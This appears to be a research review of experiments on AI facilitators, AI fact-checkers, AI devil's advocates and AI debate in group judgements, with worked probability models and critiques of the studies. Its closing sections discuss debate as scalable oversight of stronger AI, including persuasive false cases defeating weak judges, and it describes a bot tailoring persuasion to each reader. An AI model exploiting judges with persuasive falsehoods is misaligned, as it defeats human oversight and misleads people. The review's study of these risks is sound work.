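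Many participants said the AI facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, but in the transcripts, participation was about as unequal with the AI as without it. People may find a facilitator inclusive even if it doesn't draw out more of what quieter members know, so experimenters need to measure contributions directly, as Alsobay and colleagues did.

The AI also affected what groups chose. One charity's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with one style of facilitator than without an AI, and 3.8 points lower with the other. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AI's summaries gave extra weight to unusual proposals by repeating them. These analyses were exploratory, but in a discussion of facts, an AI that repeats someone's wrong figure in a neat summary could similarly make it more persuasive, even without endorsing it.

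Newer AI facilitators can learn when to stay silent. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a language model analyzed 432 facilitated conversations and wrote rules for facilitating, which other models tested and revised. The resulting facilitator decides after each participant's message whether to speak. For example, it stays out of rapid exchanges and gives people time to answer one another's questions.

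In 462 live conversations, the AI facilitator used 29% fewer words than facilitators with hand-written instructions, and participants reported less friction. The rate of unanimous agreement on which charity should get a donation was 83.8%, compared with 88.2% for the hand-written versions, but the difference was not significant. The two sets of conversations came from separate studies, and participants were not randomly assigned between them, so differences between the participants may have affected the results.

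Liu and colleagues also found that the learned rules sometimes led the facilitator to accept quick agreement where the AI judge used for scoring would have asked more questions. This may keep a discussion about charities pleasant, but it could do harm when everyone starts with the same false belief. Training a facilitator on comfort and agreement gives it no direct incentive to challenge a wrong consensus, but training it on claims with an answer key would.

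An AI can also prepare people before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 391 groups of three to different seven-minute activities before a policy discussion. Some participants talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

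Discussions after the chatbot conversation scored higher on an index of giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and seeking common ground, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.27 compared with writing alone. The language model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions, although the researchers checked its scores against another model's and a sample of human ratings.

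Asking people to separate what they know from what they assume could plausibly help them judge facts, especially if they do it before hearing others' views. But a well-argued and respectful discussion can still end in a false conclusion. A study could test whether the better arguments lead to more accurate verdicts by having groups do the same exercise before discussing a set of true and false claims, and collecting each person's private answers before and after the discussion.

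## AI that gives the group evidence or a verdict, or votes separately

An AI that looks things up or gives its own verdict can help a group even when nobody in it has the relevant knowledge. How much it helps depends on how often it is right and how people respond when it is wrong.

### A bot that always had the right answer

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, added an AI to online networks around the time of the 2024 US presidential election. The 1,265 participants joined live sessions of 10 to 28 people, and each session had three rounds. In each round, participants rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale and gave their reasons. They then read three other responses and rated the statement again. All three responses came from other participants in the control condition,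 while a bot built on GPT-4o-mini wrote one of the three in the treatment condition.

The bot tailored its response to each reader, using demographic details and personality scores to predict which news outlets the person preferred and which style of argument would suit them. It then wrote up to four sentences, drawing on a database of over 70,000 news articles.

People who saw the bot's response moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 points in the control condition. The extra 0.25 points is a modest gain on a scale whose ends are four points apart. The paper's main table of belief shifts appears to have the two labels swapped, but the text and supplementary tables both show the larger shift for people who saw the bot.

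Accuracy improved on both true and false statements, so general suspicion doesn't explain the gain. Ratings of true statements moved 0.34 points towards the correct answer with the bot and 0.11 without it, and ratings of false statements moved 0.37 and 0.09. The average ratings of true and false statements therefore moved about half a point further apart with the bot than without it. Proma and colleagues don't report AUC, so some of this difference could reflect people moving towards the ends of the scale.

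The bigger limitation is that the experimenters told the bot whether each statement was true. For a false statement, they began its instructions by stating that the information was false and asked for facts to disprove it, so the bot could hardly pick the wrong side. The experiment therefore measures how far people follow a correct source, not how often an AI would be right on its own.

The sample messages show that a correct verdict can come with a poor argument. One message argued against the false statement that US population trends had never recovered since COVID in 2020. It cited growing immunity and the end of the public health emergency, neither of which shows that population growth had recovered. The bot could probably have written an equally fluent message for the other side if the experimenters had given it the wrong label.

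It is also unclear whether the tailoring made any difference, because no group saw an untailored bot. The experiment produced no group verdicts, since each participant had their own bot and gave their own rating.

After each round, people chose three of six respondents to follow, which made those respondents more likely to appear in the next round. About 70% of the treatment group followed the bot at least once, and over half of those followed it in all three rounds. Proma and colleagues also report that people with a bot followed humans who were more accurate. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), the initial ratings of the people followed averaged 1.55 with the bot and 2.02 without it.

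But the scoring rule favours the treatment group. It leaves out the most accurate respondent each participant followed. For someone who followed the bot and two humans, that was the bot, so both humans still counted, while someone who followed three humans lost the most accurate of them. If ratings were spread evenly over the five points and everyone picked humans at random, someone who followed the bot would score 2.0 on average and someone who followed three humans would score 2.6, where lower is more accurate. The published follow rates imply that people followed the bot in roughly half to 60% of rounds, so the rule alone could produce a gap of about 0.3, which is most of the difference between the groups. The evidence that the bot changed which humans people trusted is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changed their beliefs.

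### When the AI gets it wrong

An earlier experiment used an AI that often failed. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, some saw fact-checks written by humans, and some could click to see ChatGPT's verdict.

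ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. It labelled only three of the 20 true headlines as true, labelled four as false and gave uncertain answers for the other 13.

Among people asked whether they believed the headlines, truth discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower for those who had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks than for those who saw none. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of one, so ChatGPT may have had no effect, but it didn't help much. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. ChatGPT could rarely have helped in this way because it seldom confirmed that a headline was true.

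The harm came from two kinds of failure. When the AI called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points. When the AI was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.1 points, perhaps because people took "unsure" as partial support. The AI was unsure about only two false headlines, so the rise may reflect those particular headlines more than the AI's uncertainty.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, so this experiment is a poor guide to what current systems can do, but how people respond to mistakes is still relevant. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1 and live web search. Each of the 705 participants rated their trust in eight headlines, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. The chatbot had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, each of which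 searched outlets that shared its leaning. Both versions also had instructions to cite fact-checking sites where possible.

Participants in the first study used both chatbots, and those in the second chose one. The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
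| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict moved people about as far as a right one on true headlines, but only a third to three fifths as far on false headlines. The chatbot may have made its mistakes on headlines for which the available evidence was misleading, where even a careful reader would have struggled to spot them. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from having a second look.

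The chatbot's politics made little difference. The main exception was that true headlines far from a person's own politics gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant. In the second study, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Both chatbots ran on the same model and drew on some of the same fact-checkers, so they would probably share many errors, even though a group whose members consulted different chatbots might appear to have several independent sources.

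Both experiments tested people one at a time. They show that individuals follow wrong advice, but not whether a group would catch the mistake by talking about it.

### How accurate AI fact-checkers are

A later study, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models chose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire". The main score was macro F1, which averages performance over the six ratings and equals 1 if every answer is right. Standard models without web search scored between about 0.1 and 0.3.

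Those scores are low partly because the test is strict. A model gets no credit for answering "false" when PolitiFact said "mostly false", although the difference would hardly matter to a group deciding whether to believe the claim. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when it only had to choose between true and false.

Reasoning modes added only 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for its smaller version, while Google's search-enabled models did worse than the standard ones and almost never cited anything. The two OpenAI models linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in about 45% of their answers. In those cases they had found the verdict they were being tested against, which is useful to someone checking an old claim but is weak evidence of how they would judge a new one.

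The models did best when given summaries of PolitiFact articles. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search system put the right article among the top six for 98% of claims, so a model could score well by copying the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to good information rather than by reasoning, but the test can't separate the two because it supplied the verdicts along with the evidence.

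These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a newer test, in which GPT-5.4 and its smaller version scored how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were. The researchers used a cut-off to turn the scores into verdicts. The three sets of tests below used different claims, so the table isn't a ranking.

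| System and material | False claims called false | True claims called true |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5, political headlines | 90% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 with search, left-leaning version, recent headlines | 90–91% | 88–91% |
| GPT-5.1 with search, right-leaning version, recent headlines | 85–91% | 80–86% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, PolitiFact claims | 92% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4, PolitiFact claims | 91% | 66% |

The newer systems recognise far more true claims than ChatGPT 3.5 did, but most still reject false claims more reliably than they recognise true ones. For GPT-5.4, these rates give a *d'* of about 1.7 and a *c* of about +0.5, a clear bias towards answering "false". Its overall accuracy was about 88%, but 91% of the claims were false or mostly false, so answering "false" every time would have scored higher. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the same rates would give 78% accuracy.

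An AI that gives a group evidence instead of a verdict can also make errors. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a test from October 2026 in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI summarised documents they were given. Their rates of unsupported content ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, so newer models don't always do better. A group that reads only the summary has no way to notice the unsupported content.

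### One adviser for five people

How much a fallible adviser helps a group depends on whether people can tell good advice from bad. Suppose people are right 60% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each of five people forms an opinion and then sees the AI's verdict. Those who agree with it keep their answer. Of those who disagree, a share *a* accept the advice when it is right and a share *b* accept it when it is wrong. The chance that a person ends up with the right answer is

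- 0.6 + 0.4*a* when the AI is right
- 0.6 × (1 − *b*) when the AI is wrong

If people accept right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 30% of the time, each member is right 84% of the time when the AI is right and 42% of the time when it is wrong. The majority of five is then right 96.8% of the time when the AI is right and 35.3% of the time when it is wrong. Overall, the group is right 0.8 × 96.8% + 0.2 × 35.3% = 84.5% of the time.

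| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Each person right | Majority right | Majority wrong when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60.0% | 68.3% | 32% |
| 34% | 20% | 68.5% | 79.7% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 70.0% | 78.6% | 84% |
| 60% | 30% | 75.6% | 84.5% | 65% |
| 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 100% |

The alternative is to keep the AI's verdict from the five people and count it as a separate vote. The best weight for an independent vote is the logarithm of the odds that it is right. That is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for a person and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the AI, so the AI's vote should count as much as 3.4 people's. Five people can then overrule it only if they all disagree with it. The group is right when the AI is right and at least one person agrees, or when the AI is wrong and all five people are right:

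0.8 × (1 − 0.4⁵) + 0.2 × 0.6⁵ = 80.7%

This is barely better than the AI alone. With these numbers, five independent people add little because they are much less accurate than the AI and rarely unanimous.

Shared advice can reach 84.5% and beat the separate vote because the separate vote's weights are the best possible only if the votes are all the information available. People who accept right advice twice as often as wrong advice add information, since they must be noticing flaws in the AI's answer or its reasons. If they accept half of all advice whether it is right or wrong, they add no such information, and the group does worse than with the separate vote.

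Shared advice also reduces the benefit of majority voting, even when people are selective. At rates of 60% and 30%, each person is right 75.6% of the time. A majority of five such people would be right 90.3% of the time if their errors were independent, but because they share an adviser, it is right 84.5% of the time. Most of the group's mistakes are now on claims the AI also gets wrong. The majority is wrong on 65% of those claims with advice, compared with 32% without it.

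Giving each person a different AI would recover the missing six points only if the AIs made mistakes on different claims, and language models often make the same ones. The model behind the six-point figure also leaves out discussion. One member who spots a flaw in the AI's answer could warn the others, or four who have accepted the answer could pressure the fifth into agreeing.

### Comparing advice with independent judgements

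In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) estimated how selective people are and compared AI advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. In this procedure, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tie-breaking procedure using ten existing datasets, which contained over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, made with and without AI advice. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without advice and worked out what the procedure would have decided. They then compared the procedure's accuracy with that of the people who had received advice.

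| Task | AI alone | Gain over advice, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.6 | 3.0 to 10.3 |
| Predicting rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 |
| Skin lesions, first dataset | 83% | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 |
| Skin lesions, second dataset | 80% | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 |
| News headlines | 52% | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
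| Tone of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 |
| Tone of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 |

The independent procedure did better in all ten datasets, and in six the interval excludes zero. Berger and colleagues report a pooled gain of 4.45 points, while the simple average of the ten gains is 3.4. The pooled figure is probably higher because the rearrest dataset, which has one of the largest gains, supplies over 60% of the cases.

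Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI usually kept their own answer. They accepted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For four of the datasets, the researchers had to infer these rates by comparing people who received advice with different people who did not. With these rates, the model above gives a group accuracy of 79.7%, slightly below the 80.7% for a separate AI vote.

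When a second person who didn't know the AI's answer broke the tie, they chose that answer 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, compared with 34% and 20% for people who had received the AI's advice. Tiebreakers were therefore worse at rejecting wrong answers, but the AI was usually right. It disagreed with the first person and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Using a tiebreaker gains 21% × (71 − 34), or 7.8 points, in the first group of cases and loses 13% × (53 − 20), or 4.3 points, in the second, for a net gain of about 3.5 points.

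The tiebreakers' 53% also shows that the errors weren't independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, a second person was wrong slightly more often than not. People and AI systems evidently find some of the same cases hard, so the worked model above probably overestimates what either method can achieve.

Explaining the AI's advice didn't remove the gap. The independent procedure did better than 11 of 16 versions of advice with explanations, about as well as two and worse than three. The 11 wins are less impressive because three were against versions that showed people highlighted words or examples but not the AI's verdict. All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time without help. People that close to guessing can't add much as tiebreakers, and those who saw the verdict of an AI that was right 87% of the time did better by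 following it.

The second person's ability matters in the other tasks too. In the datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the least accurate third scored 8 points higher with the independent procedure than with advice, and the most accurate third scored 1.9 points higher. People at every level did worse with the independent procedure than with advice if their tiebreaker came from the least accurate third.

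The deepfake and headline datasets are the most relevant to judging factual claims. The deepfake result is fairly clear. The headline data come from the ChatGPT 3.5 experiment described earlier, and the AI scored only 52% because Berger and colleagues counted every "unsure" answer as wrong. In practice, an AI could abstain when its answer is "unsure" and leave the decision to the people. The headline dataset is also the only one of the ten in which a chatbot gave the advice; the others used specialised classifiers or risk models.

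There is a more basic problem with applying these results to groups. The independent procedure called on a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, so Berger and colleagues were comparing one advised person with a team that sometimes had two people. With people right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure is right

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 74.4%

of the time. The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. One person who accepts advice at the observed rates is right 68.5% of the time, six points less. With five people in each arm, the gap between advice and a separate AI vote was only one point. Much of the advantage in the smaller comparison may therefore come from having a second person.

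The procedure can also be less accurate than the AI alone, as in this example. Berger and colleagues say it narrowed the gap in the datasets where advised people did worse than the AI. They argue that people should stay involved anyway for legal and ethical reasons, because people, unlike algorithms, can be held accountable.

None of the ten datasets includes people discussing a case. A trial could show half of its groups the AI's verdict before they talk. The other groups would vote before seeing the verdict, which would then count as a separate vote. This would compare using the AI as an adviser with using it as an independent voter, with the same number of people in each condition.

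### Evidence from medical diagnosis

Some of the most direct tests of working with an AI have involved doctors, though mostly one doctor at a time. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, a doctor and an AI assessed a case independently, then the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Average scores were 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the doctor did, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. That was not significantly different from the scores of doctors working with it, but there is no sign that the doctors improved on the AI.

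AI can also make people more accurate by training them before they vote, without influencing their judgement of the case at hand. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of people diagnosing cancer, those who had AI help only during training were 3.2 points more accurate afterwards than those who had none. Help during the task raised accuracy by 7.7 points. Training might still help a group more than its smaller gain suggests, because members who vote without seeing the AI's answer can't all copy its mistake on that case, though they could have learned the same bad habits from it.

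Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for mixed groups in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They combined doctors' existing diagnoses with language models' diagnoses on more than 2,100 written cases. Groups containing both doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems. As with Berger and colleagues' procedure, this was a simulation, and the doctors didn't discuss the cases with one another.

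The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* adds that the advantage holds particularly for open-ended questions with many possible answers, rather than yes/no decisions. One reason to expect this is that agreement between a person and an AI is much weaker evidence about a true/false claim than about a diagnosis. Suppose again that a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 80%, independently. On a true/false claim, they are both right 48% of the time and both wrong 8% of the time. When both are wrong they must give the same answer, so their shared answer is right in 86% of the cases where they agree. If a question has ten equally likely wrong answers, they agree on a wrong one only 0.8% of the time, and their shared answer is right in 98% of cases.

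## AI that argues the other side

People who accept an AI's verdict also accept its mistakes. An AI can instead push a group to test what its members already believe. Some systems challenge the majority view, and others add arguments that nobody has raised. Researchers have also had two AIs argue for opposite answers while people decide which is right.

### When contradicting people helps

An AI that always opposes the majority will sometimes oppose a majority that is right. Whether it improves the group's accuracy depends on how often the majority is wrong, and on whether people who are wrong change their minds more easily than people who are right.

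Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured how easily individuals give way. In one part of their experiment, an AI argued that a claim about COVID-19 was true or that it was false, with the side chosen at random. When it argued against someone who was wrong, that person switched to the right answer 75% of the time. When it argued against someone who was right, that person switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time. If a share *p* of people start out right and the AI contradicts everyone, then

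share right afterwards = 0.49*p* + 0.75(1 − *p*)

| Right before | Right after the AI contradicts everyone |
|---|---|
| 20% | 70% |
| 40% | 65% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 90% | 52% |

At these rates, contradicting people helps only if fewer than about 60% of them start out right. A short objection in a group chat would probably move fewer people than a full argument with sources. But if it halved both switching rates, the gains and losses would also halve, and the break-even point would stay the same. In Burdea and Woon's experiment, silent majorities were right 92% of the time on easy statements and 22% on hard ones, so the same AI could do a lot of harm on the easy statements and a lot of good on the hard ones.

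The AI can't identify which claims are hard, but it can use the vote split to choose when to step in. If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, a 3–2 majority is right 60% of the time and a unanimous group 88%. An AI that steps in when everyone agrees would then challenge the groups most likely to be right. Unanimous groups are less reliable when their members share misleading evidence. In the earlier example where the evidence misleads on a third of claims, they are right only 67% of the time.

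A challenge might also work without persuading anyone, by making it easier for members with private doubts to speak. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people went along with a wrong majority about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. That person was right, but an AI that objects to every majority also encourages dissenters who are wrong.

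### A devil's advocate in groups of three

A devil's advocate argues against the group's view, whether or not they believe the argument. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to GPT-3.5 in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Their 350 participants worked in 120 groups of three, some of which lost a member during the study.

Each group judged whether eight criminal defendants had reoffended within two years. For each defendant, members read a profile that included age, race and criminal record, and each made a private prediction. They then saw the prediction of a statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text and predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group verdict, and members earned a bonus if it was right.

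RiskComp was deliberately trained on flawed data that left out Black defendants with relatively few previous offences. In the experiment, it was right on 37.5% of cases involving such defendants and 62.5% of the others. Participants had little warning of this weakness, because the practice cases included no one from that group and RiskComp got 75% of them right.

The devil's advocate opposed either the majority's first prediction or RiskComp's. It either posted three short criticisms at the start and then stayed silent, or joined the conversation and replied when someone argued for the position it opposed. Some groups had no devil's advocate.

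Only the conversational version that opposed RiskComp significantly raised accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269, *p* = 0.047). A right-or-wrong outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the gain was at most about seven percentage points. The evidence for this gain is also weak, because Chiang and colleagues compared four versions with the same control groups. The simplest correction for four comparisons multiplies the *p*-value by four, which gives 0.19.

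Neither version that opposed the majority had a significant effect on accuracy. The conversational one was tested with only 17 groups, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may not have argued well enough to change people's minds, or that hearing their own views attacked made people less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the conversational AI challenged the majority than when it challenged RiskComp.

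A useful devil's advocate would help groups follow RiskComp's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones, but none of the four versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions. Accuracy improved mainly for the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on. The devil's advocate was given RiskComp's predictions but no information about its training, so it had no basis for objecting more strongly where RiskComp was unreliable.

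Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. A developer who chose between versions based on users' ratings of the discussion might drop the version that helped most.

Later trials had an AI argue the other side in groups with unequal power, but they did not test accuracy. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) put 48 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and an AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used the same structure with 96 people in 24 groups. The seniors believed they could decide whether the junior got a bonus, and the instructions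 led the two sides to prefer different options. In some groups, the AI wrote its own counterarguments. In others, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

The AI's own counterarguments somewhat improved juniors' satisfaction. Relaying private messages increased juniors' participation but made them feel less safe and less satisfied. About 80% of the time, groups still chose what the seniors preferred. The experiment's tasks, choosing a team leader or a contractor, had no correct answer, so the results can't show whether dissent improved the decisions.

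Having an AI relay a real member's doubts is still worth testing on claims known to be true or false. A real member's doubt is some evidence that the majority is wrong, whereas an AI told to object at set times will do so however strong the majority's case is. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) makes a related point about groups of AI agents, in which those with the right answer can correct a wrong majority only if they speak up.

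Other work provides even less evidence. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) applies the devil's advocate to interaction design, where answers can't be scored as right or wrong. Córdova and colleagues built a facilitator that could challenge early agreement, but it also summarised and nudged quiet members, so nobody knows how much the challenges contributed.

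### Arguments that nobody has raised

An AI can broaden a discussion without opposing anyone in particular. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested ArgumentBot in two randomised trials with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether AI should be used in healthcare. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. Two, five and eight minutes in, a language model identified which of these arguments had not come up, and the bot posted one of the missing ones at random, beginning with "Have you considered".

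In the first trial, groups mentioned an average of 16.2 distinct arguments with the bot and 14.7 without it. In the second, the average rose from 15.4 to 17.4 when the bot was labelled a moderator and to 16.6 when it was labelled an AI moderator. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, its effect on the number of arguments each person made was significant only in the first trial.

These are modest gains for a bot that adds three arguments itself. Vuk and colleagues counted arguments that people took up from the bot along with their own, so much of the increase could come from people responding to its messages. The bot did not make participation more equal. In the second trial, people with the bot felt they had less opportunity to take part, and in most versions they rated the discussion as less representative.

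A group can consider a wider range of arguments without becoming more accurate. Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator got groups to mention more facts, but the groups were no more likely to choose the best city. Adding missing arguments can even mislead a group. For example, if a group judging a true claim has already raised six good arguments for it and one against, most of the missing arguments are likely to be against it. A bot that picks among them at random will then make the evidence look more evenly balanced than it is.

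AI personas carry the same risk. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues used survey answers from over 12,000 people in the Netherlands to create personas with different views on climate policy. During a group discussion, their AI identified a persona whose view was missing and presented that view with counterarguments and evidence. They compared this with an AI that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

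Most groups moved towards the middle with the personas, while two of the four groups moved further in their original direction with the summarising AI. The experiment had only 16 students, who each tried both systems, and it didn't include any discussions without AI. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and they chose policies with no correct answer. On a factual claim, moving towards the middle would help a group that was confidently wrong but harm one that was confidently right.

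### Two AIs before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes their first demonstration. Two AIs saw a picture of a 5, and one had to argue that it was a 6. The AIs took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model, which then identified the number correctly 89% of the time, compared with 59% when it saw random pixels.

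Tests with language models and human judges came later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Rahman and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o argue over COVID-19 claims, using reference sources, while a person questioned them for three rounds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments. Each person read a single debate.

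All three experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows the share of correct answers. The unaided figure for Khan and colleagues comes from judges who saw only the question and the possible answers. For the other two experiments, it is the same people's accuracy before the debate or advice.

| Experiment | Single adviser | Debate |
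|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people (60% unaided) | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, language models (48% unaided) | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 61% before, 60% after | 63% before, 70% after |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 51% before, 49% after | 41% before, 58% after |

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate did better because it mostly changed the minds of people who were wrong. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer after the debate, while only four (11%) of the 38 who started out right switched away from it. The single adviser changed the minds of 41% of those who were wrong and 44% of those who were right, so it persuaded people without helping them tell true claims from false ones. It also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

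The direct comparison between debates and an adviser is less certain, because the people who read debates started ten points less accurate than those who had an adviser. They finished nine points ahead, but a rough 95% interval for that final gap runs from −6 to +24 points.

The answer key is also open to argument. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. One statement counted as true is that the United States constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. According to the debater defending it, the ban came in 1973 and Concorde's first commercial flights in 1976. A careful reader could reject the statement because the ban came before those flights, and be marked wrong.

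### Judges with different prior beliefs

Rahman and colleagues chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. Together, the judges completed 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser, on claims from a set of 121.

| Judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63% before, 56% after | 64% before, 71% after |
| Sceptical | 59% before, 64% after | 62% before, 69% after |

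Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after a session with a single adviser, and sceptical judges were about five points more accurate. Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. The gaps differed because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Debate's advantage among sceptics was not significant (*p* = 0.2). A figure caption in the paper gives *p* < 0.01 for it, but the sample is too small for a five-point gap to be that significant.

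Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debate (Brier score 0.231, where lower is better) than after a session with a single adviser (0.335). Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so confidence was only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after the single adviser.

### A weak comparison

Comparing debate with an adviser that is wrong half the time makes debate look good. Rahman and colleagues' figures make it possible to estimate how a better adviser would have done. Their judges ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. With an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would have been right

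0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37% = 70%

of the time, the same as with debate. With one that was right 90% of the time, the figure is 79%. This assumes that an honest mistake is as persuasive as a deliberate case for the wrong answer. Some of the AI fact-checkers described earlier were right well over 70% of the time, so a group with access to one of them might do better to ask for its verdict than to stage a debate.

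Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that the randomly assigned adviser is a weak baseline. They tested debate on nine tasks, with language models as judges. Debate beat this adviser on all nine, but clearly beat the judge answering alone only on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Even on those tasks, judges did better when they could read the text themselves.

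Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to argue for. Judges were as likely to believe the adviser when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When a second AI argued against the adviser, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting its right ones. Debate is therefore most useful when an AI's mistakes are serious and people can't spot them unaided.

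### When a persuasive false case wins

Debate favours the truth if the true side is easier to argue. Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A debater's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is its rating minus its opponent's. If a model is rated 100 points higher when it argues for the right answer than for the wrong one, a judge will pick the right answer 64% of the time in a debate between two copies of it. A more persuasive model helps only if this gap widens. If its rating rises by 100 points on the true side and 150 on the false side, the judge's accuracy falls to 57%.

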